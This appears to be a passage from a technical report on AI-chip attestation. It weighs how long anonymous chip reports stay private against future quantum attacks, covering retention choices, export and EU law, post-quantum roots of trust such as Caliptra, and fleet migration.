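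At 18 minutes per logarithm, one machine would take about 62,000 years to decrypt all 1.826 billion connections, whereas breaking a verifier's own archive of group signatures takes only two logarithms. But there could be far fewer connections. If each data centre had 1,000 chips and sent all their reports over one connection a day, one machine would need about 62 years, and 20 machines about three. Some systems also save time by resuming earlier connections without a new key exchange, so one logarithm can expose a whole chain of connections.

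An attacker interested in one data centre on one day would need to decrypt only one connection. They would not have to break the group signature, because the recording shows which network address sent the report. Even without decrypting the connection, they could see from the recording when that address sent something and compare the time with an archive stolen from the verifier.

Chip designers can prevent later decryption, as far as anyone knows, by using a post-quantum key exchange for the connection. By late 2025, over half of the human-initiated traffic on Cloudflare's network already used one. A post-quantum key exchange doesn't hide the sender's address or protect connections that somebody has already recorded.

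### How many reports are at risk

If a fleet sends $r$ reports a day, has been reporting for $t$ days, and the longest-lived copy of each report lasts $R$ days, then the number of reports an attacker could find is

$$N = r \cdot \min(R, t).$$

In the example fleet, $r$ is one million and $t$ is 1,826 days at the end of the five years.

| How long copies last | Reports at risk after five years | Reports per chip |
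|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 million | 1 |
| 90 days | 90 million | 90 |
| 6 months (183 days) | 183 million | 183 |
| 90 days, plus backups kept for a year | 455 million | 455 |
| 5 years or more | 1.826 billion | 1,826 |

A 90-day limit therefore removes 95% of the reports, but the remaining 90 million still come from all one million chips. An attacker who unmasked them would learn who owned which chips during the last three months, though the owners' earlier history would be gone.

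The formula assumes that the fleet is still reporting. Once reporting stops, a 90-day archive empties in three months and a five-year archive in five years. If a suitable quantum computer appeared eight years after the first report, the five-year archive would still hold the fleet's last two years of reports, about 730 million.

The formula also covers only a single theft. An intruder who copied a 90-day archive every 90 days would have all 1.826 billion reports after 21 copies, so short retention gives little protection against a thief with permanent access, such as a bribed administrator.

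### Keeping less than a full report

A verifier can delete the signature, which identifies the chip, and keep something smaller. The table compares keeping full reports with five ways to do this. The sizes are for the example fleet over five years and assume 50 bytes for each result and one 100 KB proof a day.

| What the verifier keeps | What an auditor can check | What a future attacker can learn | Size |
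|---|---|---|---|
| Full reports with pairing-based signatures | everything, including which chip sent a report | which chip sent every report | 351 GB for the signatures alone |
| Results without signatures | what the verifier wrote down | clues in the contents, such as rare firmware | 91 GB |
| Daily counts | totals and trends | whatever very small counts reveal | under 1 MB |
| Encrypted reports whose key the verifier later destroys | everything before the key's destruction, nothing afterwards | nothing, unless a copy of the key survives or the cipher fails | 351 GB |
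| Salted hashes in a log | whether the verifier logged a report that somebody presents | how many reports arrived, and when | 58 GB, or 58 KB for daily summaries |
| Hash-based proofs | that valid signatures existed for the stated contents | the stated contents | 183 MB |

The verifier could keep only the result of its check, without the report's signature. For example, it might record that on 14 March 2029 it received a valid report for a certain model and firmware version. The draft format by Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues would allow something similar, since it makes the raw evidence optional. An auditor has to trust the verifier, because without the signature nobody can check that the report existed. The verifier can add its own signature to the result, but this proves only who wrote it. Recording the date without the exact time would make the result harder to match with a network log.

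**Daily counts** reveal even less, but they aren't always harmless. Suppose the count for a rare firmware version drops from 300 to 299 on a day when one known machine is switched off, then returns to 300 the next day. An attacker could infer that the machine ran that version. The verifier can make this inference harder by rounding counts or merging all versions with fewer than, say, 1,000 chips.

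**Encrypted reports.** The verifier encrypts each day's reports under a new symmetric key and destroys the key after 90 days. Any backup copies of the reports then become unreadable, provided that the keys were never backed up. The verifier has to reliably erase a 32-byte key instead of finding every copy of a million reports. It could also use a separate key for each firmware version each day, so that it could keep the evidence about one version and let the rest expire.

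The protection is computational, since it assumes that nobody can break the cipher. As with DGSP's tags, a 256-bit key is the safer choice. A verifier could avoid this assumption by encrypting with a random key as long as the data, using it only once and then destroying it. However, it would have to store and reliably erase 351 gigabytes of key. With either method, outsiders can't confirm that the key has been destroyed, just as they can't with an opening key.

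**Salted hashes.** A hash function turns a file into a short value, such as 32 bytes, from which nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file. The verifier adds a random number, called a salt, before hashing so that an attacker can't test guesses. If the log contained plain hashes of serial numbers, someone could hash all million serial numbers in about a second and match them to the entries. If it contained plain hashes of DAA pseudonyms, whoever held a chip could regenerate its old pseudonyms and look for their hashes. Anyone who had the salts could run the same tests, so the verifier should delete the salts together with the reports.

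The verifier can keep one hash per day instead of all of them. It hashes the day's hashes in pairs, then does the same with the results, and repeats this until one value, the root, is left. For a million reports, this takes 20 rounds. Publishing the root every day commits the verifier to that day's whole list. Anyone who has kept a report, its salt and the 20 neighbouring hashes on the way to the root (640 bytes) can later prove that the report was in the list. Five years of roots take up 58 kilobytes and reveal nothing about any chip.

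**Hash-based proofs.** A STARK is a proof that a computation was carried out correctly, and its security relies only on hash functions. A verifier could use one to prove that it had a valid signature for certain contents, then delete the signature. An auditor could check the proof instead of trusting the verifier. The proof would have to be truly zero-knowledge, which some implementations are not, because otherwise it might reveal information about the signature. It would also need a reliable date showing that it was made before quantum computers could forge pairing-based signatures. After that point, anyone could forge a signature and produce a valid proof that they had it.

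A single proof could cover a whole day's reports and give an auditor counts they could check. It could show, for example, that the published root represents one million valid reports, 300 of which named a particular firmware version. This design is an extrapolation from what such proofs can do in general, and computing a million pairing checks inside a proof would take a lot of computation.

The opening authority can trace a chip only from a full report or from an encrypted report whose key still exists. Keeping reports in any other form protects against future attackers but prevents this tracing.

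### Why somebody might need old reports

Violations can be discovered years after they happen. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major NVIDIA customer, helped supply restricted chips to China. Investigators in such a case would want to know when particular chips disappeared from their registered sites.

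Anonymous reports would be of limited help to smuggling investigators. The reports contain no location, so a smuggled chip that kept reporting would look normal. If it went silent, the daily count would fall by one, but nobody could tell which chip was missing without opening the other reports. With 90-day retention, the authority could still open a recent day's reports to find out which chips are silent now, but not when each one fell silent, which might be the most important fact in a prosecution.

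Treaty disputes need evidence that both sides can check. If one country claims that another's chips ran forbidden firmware, its own inspectors' record of the result is unlikely to convince others, but a stored signature might. A short retention period could still work if the treaty set a deadline for complaints and required verifiers to keep any disputed reports. However, a state that discovered a violation after the deadline would no longer have the reports as evidence.

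An owner may also need a report to answer a false accusation. Suppose that in 2040 somebody produces a report dated 2029 that names forbidden firmware and opens to a certain company's chip. By 2040, somebody could have forged it. If the verifier published daily roots in 2029, the accuser has to show that the report belongs to the list for its date, which a forger couldn't do.

The owner could go further and prove which report the chip sent. The chip would have to save the random numbers $a$ and $b$ from its signature, and the owner would keep them with the report, its salt and the 640 bytes of hashes. Anyone given these could remove the mask from $T_3$ and see the chip's credential. Even a quantum computer would not help the owner cheat, because only one $a$ fits a given $T_1$ and only one $b$ fits a given $T_2$. The verifier could delete its own copy. But a government could order every owner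 to hand over $a$ and $b$, and would then not need an opening key.

A verifier can also keep different reports for different periods. If it kept the reports of 300 suspicious chips for five years and all others for 90 days, about 90.5 million reports would be at risk, only slightly more than with a 90-day limit for all chips. This works only if the verifier knows at the time which reports are suspicious.

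### What the law requires

No existing law sets a retention period for anonymous chip reports. Several rules might apply to them or to the records around them.

Section 762.6 of the US Bureau of Industry and Security's export regulations, *Period of retention*, requires exporters to keep records for five years from the latest of several events, including the export itself, any known re-export or diversion, and any other end of the transaction. If a company exported a chip in January 2027 and learned that the buyer had re-exported it in June 2030, it would have to keep the records until June 2035. If a government agency has asked for a record, even informally, nobody may destroy it without that agency's written permission, even after the five years are over.

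These rules apply more clearly to the join record than to the reports. The Export Administration Regulations' *Part 762* (2001) applies them to exports from the United States and known re-exports or diversions. C.H. Robinson, a logistics company, lists contracts, correspondence, notes and books of account among the documents that exporters must keep. A manufacturer's list of which chip went to which buyer seems similar to these, but a daily firmware report from a chip sold years ago does not, unless an export licence required it. An attacker could therefore find a join record kept to comply with the law even if all the reports were gone, but would have no reports to match it against.

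Sanctions law can extend the period. The US Treasury's sanctions office issued a rule in September 2024 raising its own record-keeping requirement from five years to ten, according to Shipping Solutions, which sells export software.

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems, not chips, so it would affect chip reports only indirectly. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* reproduces the rule that providers of high-risk AI systems must keep technical documentation, quality-management papers, decisions by testing bodies and declarations of conformity for ten years after putting the system on the market. A provider might describe its use of attestation in these documents, but Article 18 doesn't require providers to keep individual reports.

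As adopted in 2024, Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. The minimum is six months, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. If a provider included chip reports in those logs, a 90-day limit would be too short, and the example fleet would have about 183 million reports at risk.

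Neither duty applies yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that an amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026. Under the new timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19*, the logging rule will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products.

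The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) favours deletion. Under the storage-limitation principle in Article 5, organisations may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as they need it for their stated purpose, though the regulation sets no fixed period. It protects only personal data, meaning information about identified or identifiable human beings, so it usually wouldn't cover a report from a company's chip but might cover one from a researcher's own workstation.

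An anonymous report from that workstation might count as personal data. Under the GDPR's preamble, the test for identifiability should consider the cost and time of identification, as well as technological developments. One could argue that a pairing-based report is identifiable because quantum computers are foreseeable, and that a plain BBS proof is not identifiable. It's uncertain whether a court would accept this.

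### The US Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act could create a new set of records about AI chips, but it had not become law by early December 2026. According to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*, a House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* then reported, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders had agreed to keep it in the final version, which Congress still had to pass.

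*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, an earlier text from the bill's sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga (2026), shows what records the Act might involve. It would have the Commerce Department require exported data-centre chips to have a mechanism that can show whether anyone has diverted them. This could be a location check over the network, a physical inventory, or a regular statement by a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for. The amendment would also allow the department to keep a record of each chip's location and current end-user, and to require manufacturers, sellers and others to supply the information.

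The amendment allows such a register but doesn't require one, and it sets no retention period. If the department added its new requirements to the existing export regulations, the five-year rule would probably apply to any records companies had to keep under them. The amendment doesn't cover chips inside the United States. It directs the department to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it develops stricter mechanisms later, but it has no provision on anonymous reporting.

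NVIDIA has started to build similar records before the law requires them. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the company will require some overseas cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. NVIDIA says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

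A register of locations and end-users would make an archive of anonymous reports more dangerous. An attacker who can sort the reports into groups by chip, but has no join record, needs outside facts to identify the groups, and the register could supply them. If it shows that 800 chips moved from one company to another in a certain week, the attacker can look for 800 groups whose reports stopped that week and later resumed. If the verifier deleted its reports after 90 days, the attacker could do this only for recent moves, however long the government kept the register.

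## Chips that stay in service longer than their cryptography is safe

An AI chip may use the same signature scheme for its whole working life, and its reports may have to stay anonymous for years after that. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems which need long-term confidentiality should change their cryptography especially early. The test that carries his name compares three periods. For chip reports, they are:

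- $x$, how long a report must stay anonymous after the chip sends it;
- $y$, how long vulnerable chips go on producing reports;
- $z$, the time until the attack works.

Some reports lose their anonymity too early if

$$x + y > z.$$

In the general version, $y$ is the time an organisation needs to replace its cryptography. For chips that can't change their scheme, $y$ is the time until the last chip is retired.

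### A fleet sold in 2027

Suppose a manufacturer sells a million chips that can make only pairing-based reports. The chips report from the start of 2027 to the start of 2033, and each report is sensitive for five years. The last reports therefore have to stay anonymous until the start of 2038, 11 years after the first reports.

If a capable quantum computer appears at the beginning of 2032, its owner can open all 1.826 billion reports from the first five years. The oldest reports are just losing their sensitivity, but the newest needed to stay anonymous until almost 2037. The chips also have a year of service left, during which they would send another 366 million reports that the attacker could open as they arrived.

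The inequality gives only a yes or a no, but the same numbers also give the size of the damage. An attack at time $z$ affects reports that are still sensitive, which means those sent after $z - x$. The chips stop reporting at $y$. If they send $r$ reports a year, the number exposed too early is

$$N = r \cdot \min(y,\; x + y - z),$$

or zero if $x + y$ is no greater than $z$. The table changes one number at a time.

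| Case | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ | Reports exposed too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in 2032, chips retire in 2033 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 2.19 billion |
| Reports sensitive for only one year | 1 | 6 | 5 | 731 million |
| Reports sensitive for ten years | 10 | 6 | 5 | 2.19 billion |
| Fleet changes to a safe scheme in 2030 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1.10 billion |
| Chips run until 2036 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 3.29 billion |
| Attack in 2035 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 1.10 billion |
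| Attack in 2038 | 5 | 6 | 11 | none |

If reports stay sensitive for ten years, the number stays the same because the attack already exposes every report. But each report has at least five sensitive years left instead of none. The formula also assumes somebody kept a copy of every report.

The designer has most control over $y$. Nobody can schedule the attack, and the owners' circumstances determine how long a report stays sensitive.

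### How long old reports stay sensitive

Nobody seems to have measured $x$ for chip reports, so a designer has to estimate it from what the reports contain. The reports in the example contain little besides a date and a firmware version, but future ones may contain more. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, suggests that chips could be used to prove roughly where they are, how much computing an AI system consumed and what type of training data it used.

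An unmasked archive of such reports could show how many chips a company used for a training run, when the run started, and whether it stopped early. A competitor would want to know this while the model was in development. Two years later, the information is worth much less because the company has probably replaced the model and moved to newer chips.

Legal risk lasts longer, because since 2024 US authorities have had ten years to bring cases over sanctions violations. A company that resold chips might worry about its old reports for that long. Investigations can also be slow, since exposing a shell company can take years. CNAS describes a smuggler who used a Malaysian shell company to order 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China.

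Governments may need the longest protection. Unmasked reports could reveal that a weapons laboratory owned 5,000 chips that everyone thought belonged to a university. As a rough comparison, US officials normally set classified information to be declassified after 10 years, or up to 25 if it is more sensitive.

If one opening key covers every owner's reports, the owner who needs anonymity for longest determines $x$ for the whole fleet. If that owner is a laboratory that needs 25 years, the reports from the 2027 fleet would have to stay anonymous until 2058.

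### How long accelerators stay at work

Company accounts give a first estimate of $y$. In 2025, Alphabet and Microsoft spread the cost of servers over up to six years, and Meta used a period of five and a half years. Amazon cut the period for some equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Later that year, the investor Michael Burry argued that such periods were too long and that AI chips lose their economic value in two or three years.

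A chip can keep reporting long after it is fully depreciated, though. Microsoft's Azure rented out machines with NVIDIA's V100 until September 2025, about eight years after NVIDIA introduced the chip. Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, said in 2025 that Google's seven- and eight-year-old accelerators were fully in use. Large cloud companies may also sell their retired chips to buyers who keep running them.

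Manufacturers also sell one generation for several years. NVIDIA announced the Hopper generation in 2022, and in December 2025 the US government agreed to let the company sell the H200, a Hopper chip, to China. If a manufacturer sold a vulnerable design from 2027 to 2029 and each chip worked for six years, $y$ would be eight years or more. Six years is a reasonable central case, but a designer should plan for ten.

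Software support can end before chips go out of service. NVIDIA dropped the V100 from its main programming toolkit in August 2025, while Azure was still renting it out. A chip that no longer gets updates can't change its signature scheme, even if its hardware would allow it.

### What silicon fixes and firmware can change

A root of trust is the small part of a chip that checks the first firmware and signs attestations. Caliptra is an open design for one, intended for data-centre processors, GPUs and other devices. According to CHIPS Alliance (2025), which maintains the Caliptra specification, Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server products. NVIDIA has contributed to the specification, but this doesn't show which of its GPUs contain Caliptra.

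During manufacturing, the vendor burns a random 512-bit seed into the chip's fuses. Permanent boot code derives an identity key from this seed, and the vendor certifies the key. The certificate is unique to the device, cannot be renewed, and expires on 31 December 9999. As in NVIDIA's GPUs, the later keys also depend on the firmware, so a firmware update changes them but not the identity key.

| Component | After the sale | What this means for anonymous reports |
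|---|---|---|
| Fused seed and identity certificate | fixed | the chip joins every new group with the same identity |
| Boot code that checks the first firmware | fixed | if it accepts only elliptic-curve signatures, a quantum attacker can forge updates |
| Arithmetic units | fixed | a new scheme runs fast only if its arithmetic fits them |
| Later firmware | replaceable | an update can add a new signature scheme |
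| Owner's key for approving firmware | replaceable | a buyer can take over from the seller |
| Group credential | replaceable | the issuer can admit the chip to a new group |

A chip can be updated without being interrupted. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification* describes an update that resets only the small processor core and leaves memory intact.

The arithmetic units are a tighter constraint. Caliptra's elliptic-curve unit works on the curve P-384, which has no usable pairing, so even today's group signatures would have to run in software. Its lattice unit, Adams Bridge, supports the NIST standards ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for encryption. ML-DSA uses a 23-bit modulus (8,380,417). The lattice DAA scheme of Chen and colleagues uses a 32-bit modulus, and the group signature of Lyubashevsky and colleagues uses a 64-bit one, so Adams Bridge is unlikely to speed up either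 scheme much.

OpenTitan, another open root-of-trust design, is more flexible in this respect. Its documentation, which Open Secura mirrors, lists a programmable accelerator for arithmetic on large numbers. A firmware update could give that accelerator new routines, though its designers built it for RSA and elliptic curves.

### Post-quantum roots of trust

Hardware support for post-quantum cryptography has improved quickly:

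- **Caliptra** added ML-DSA in version 2.0, in July 2025, for checking firmware and for certificates. Version 2.1 added ML-KEM, and the CHIPS Alliance release notes mention countermeasures against side-channel attacks, which extract keys from a chip's power use or timing.
- **OpenTitan's** production chip can check its boot firmware with SLH-DSA, NIST's hash-based signature standard, according to Google.
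- **Trusted platform modules** got a post-quantum specification in March 2026. The Trusted Computing Group chose ML-KEM for endorsement keys, which prove that a module is genuine, and ML-DSA for attestation keys.
- **SPDM**, the protocol through which accelerators send attestations to their host computer, added post-quantum algorithms in version 1.4, from 2025.

A specification doesn't change the chips already in data centres, such as NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, whose attestation keys use elliptic curves. The Trusted Computing Group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* (2026) distinguishes "PQC-ready" TPMs from "PQC-upgradable" ones, which a secure update can make ready. The update process must itself resist quantum attacks, or an attacker could forge the update. As of August 2026, the group had not yet started certifying TPMs as PQC-ready.

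Boot code matters most because nobody can repair it later. Caliptra has a fuse setting that turns on checks with LMS, an older hash-based signature scheme. With this check, a chip can safely accept new firmware even after elliptic-curve signatures fail.

None of these standards makes reports anonymous. Each chip has its own ML-DSA key, and the certificate for that key identifies the chip, as an elliptic-curve certificate does. Caliptra puts the manufacturer's 128-bit serial number into the certificates it generates. ML-KEM protects encrypted connections against people who record data now and decrypt it later, so Microsoft's description of Caliptra 2.1 as a defence against them is right for those connections. It doesn't apply to ML-DSA signatures, because they don't hide the chip's identity.

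Customers may even want to identify the device. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) recommends that cloud companies let customers verify hardware serial numbers to confirm they got the machine they were promised. The group's announcement of the new specification doesn't mention a post-quantum replacement for DAA. A company could therefore move its entire fleet to post-quantum attestation without making its reports any more anonymous.

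### Anonymous reports from standard hardware

A chip that has only ML-DSA could still send anonymous reports if it used a new key for each one. The following design extrapolates to ML-DSA from DGSP, a hash-based scheme that already uses one-time keys. At the factory, the chip creates 1,826 key pairs from independent random seeds. The issuer signs each public key without adding a name or number, and records in a private log which chip it belongs to. A report contains one public key, the issuer's signature on it and the chip's signature on the message. With the largest version of ML-DSA, each report takes up 11.8 KB, and the example archive takes up 21.6 terabytes.

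The hardware for this exists. *Adams Bridge Accelerator* (Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues, 2026) reports that creating a key takes 26 microseconds and signing takes 61. The chip can store each private key as its 32-byte seed, as an IETF draft recommends for device keys on small devices. All 1,826 seeds take 58 KB. The certified public keys take 13 MB, which the host computer can store.

Anonymity would not depend on the hardness of lattice problems. Every chip's public keys come from the same random process, so even an attacker with unlimited computing power could not tell from the stored reports which keys belong to the same chip. As in DGSP, the issuer could trace every report and sign in a chip's name. It would trace reports using its log instead of an opening key.

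### Moving a fleet to a new scheme

A fleet whose chips can accept new firmware doesn't have to keep its first scheme until it retires. The move could work like this:

1. The issuer sets up a new group with a post-quantum scheme, and the opening authority creates a new opening key.
2. The manufacturer sends out firmware that contains the new scheme. Each chip checks the update, preferably with a hash-based or lattice signature.
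3. The chip creates a new secret and asks to join. It signs the request with its identity key and attests that it runs the new firmware.
4. The issuer checks the certificate and the attestation, then sends the new credential, encrypted so that only this chip can read it.
5. On a fixed date, all chips start using the new credential and delete the old one. Verifiers stop accepting reports under the old group key.

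If the identity key uses elliptic curves, the third step must be finished before an attacker can compute discrete logarithms. After that, the attacker could compute a chip's private key from its certificate and join in its place. With a single logarithm, they could also compute the manufacturer's root key and certify chips that don't exist. An issuer could then rely only on physical inspection, which is hard to do for a million chips. A chip that also has an ML-DSA identity doesn't face this deadline.

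The amount of data is manageable. In Chen and colleagues' scheme, each chip sends a 14.4 KB proof when it joins, so the whole fleet would send about 14 GB. Their sample parameters allow for $2^{40}$ members, about a trillion.

A gradual switch to new credentials would weaken anonymity while it lasted. If 990,000 chips had switched and 10,000 had not, a report under the old key would have to come from one of those 10,000. Chips should therefore collect their new credentials over several months but all start using them on the same day.

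Some owners will not update their chips. Offline licensing, one of the mechanisms CNAS describes, would help, because a chip would need a valid licence to run and the licensor could make each renewal depend on an update. Owners will want to be sure that the update works, because a chip that failed to join the new group might look like a counterfeit. The Trusted Computing Group points out that a single wrong attestation result can condemn hardware worth millions.

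Changing to a new scheme protects only later reports, since nobody can re-encrypt stored copies. If the 2027 fleet changes at the beginning of 2030, the old scheme must remain secure until 2035 instead of 2038, but 1.10 billion reports still depend on it.

Old reports can also help an attacker trace new ones. Suppose an attacker breaks the anonymity of the reports from 2029 and finds that all 300 chips with a rare firmware version belonged to one company. If 300 reports a day still list that version in January 2030, the attacker can guess whose they are without breaking the new scheme.

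### Whether a security controller can do the work

Memory may limit whether the small processor in a root of trust can compute a lattice group signature. Caliptra 2.1 has a 32-bit core with 256 KiB of memory for data and 256 KiB for instructions, twice as much of each as Caliptra 1.0. Darjeeling, the OpenTitan version for integration into larger chips, has 64 KiB of main memory and another 1 MiB that it shares. The security controllers in commercial GPUs may be larger or smaller.

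A 200 KB signature of the kind Lyubashevsky and colleagues designed would fill three quarters of Caliptra 2.1's data memory, which would also have to hold the key, the random masks and the intermediate results. Caliptra 1.0 could not hold the signature. The chip could save memory by sending out parts of the signature as it finishes them and generating the public matrices piece by piece from a short seed, but this would take careful programming.

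The DAA scheme of Chen and colleagues is a better fit. With their sample parameters, the secret values in a signature are 59 polynomials, each with 128 32-bit coefficients, which take 30 KB. The random masks take another 30 KB. The two main public matrices would take 272 KB, so the chip would have to generate them row by row.

Chen and colleagues have not implemented their scheme and give no running times, so the following is a rough estimate. Multiplying the matrices by the masks takes 531 polynomial products. With the simplest method, each needs $128^2$ multiplications, for a total of 8.7 million. At ten clock cycles per multiplication and Caliptra's 400 MHz, this takes about 0.2 seconds. A signature needs two such steps and several others, and the chip sometimes has to discard its answer and start again. A reasonable guess is a few seconds per report, which would be fast enough for one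 report a day.

### Sharing the work with the host

In Chen and colleagues' scheme, the security chip stores its 0.77 KB secret key and the host computer stores the credential. The chip and the host exchange intermediate results over several rounds to make a signature.

Splitting the work between the security chip and the host saves more memory than time. In the protocol as described, the chip still picks all the random masks and multiplies them by the full matrices, while the host adds the parts that depend on the credential. Reducing the chip's work further would require a different protocol.

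If the scheme had an opening authority, the signature would also have to carry the chip's encrypted identity. The chip's owner also owns the host and may want the report to be untraceable, so the protocol must not let the host replace the encrypted identity with another number.

The owner could also attack the chip directly. Caliptra's designers treat attacks that open the chip package as out of scope, and CNAS notes that commercial mechanisms are not usually built to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. Adams Bridge does protect its own calculations by splitting secret values into random parts. Bisheh-Niasar and colleagues tested its critical parts with up to a million measurements and found no leakage of the simplest kind. A new scheme in software would lack this protection unless it were added, which would slow the calculation.

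Better cryptographic hardware would take up very little space on an AI chip. CHIPS Alliance's *Adam's Bridge Hardware Specification* gives an area of 0.11 square millimetres for the whole lattice unit in a 5-nanometre process, about 0.013% of the area of NVIDIA's H100. The unit's 58 KiB or so of memory takes up 0.024 square millimetres. At that density, an extra 1 MiB would need about 0.4 square millimetres, or 0.05% of an H100. A manufacturer could fit this memory and a lattice unit that handles larger moduli into a chip it is designing now, but it can't add either to a chip it has already sold.
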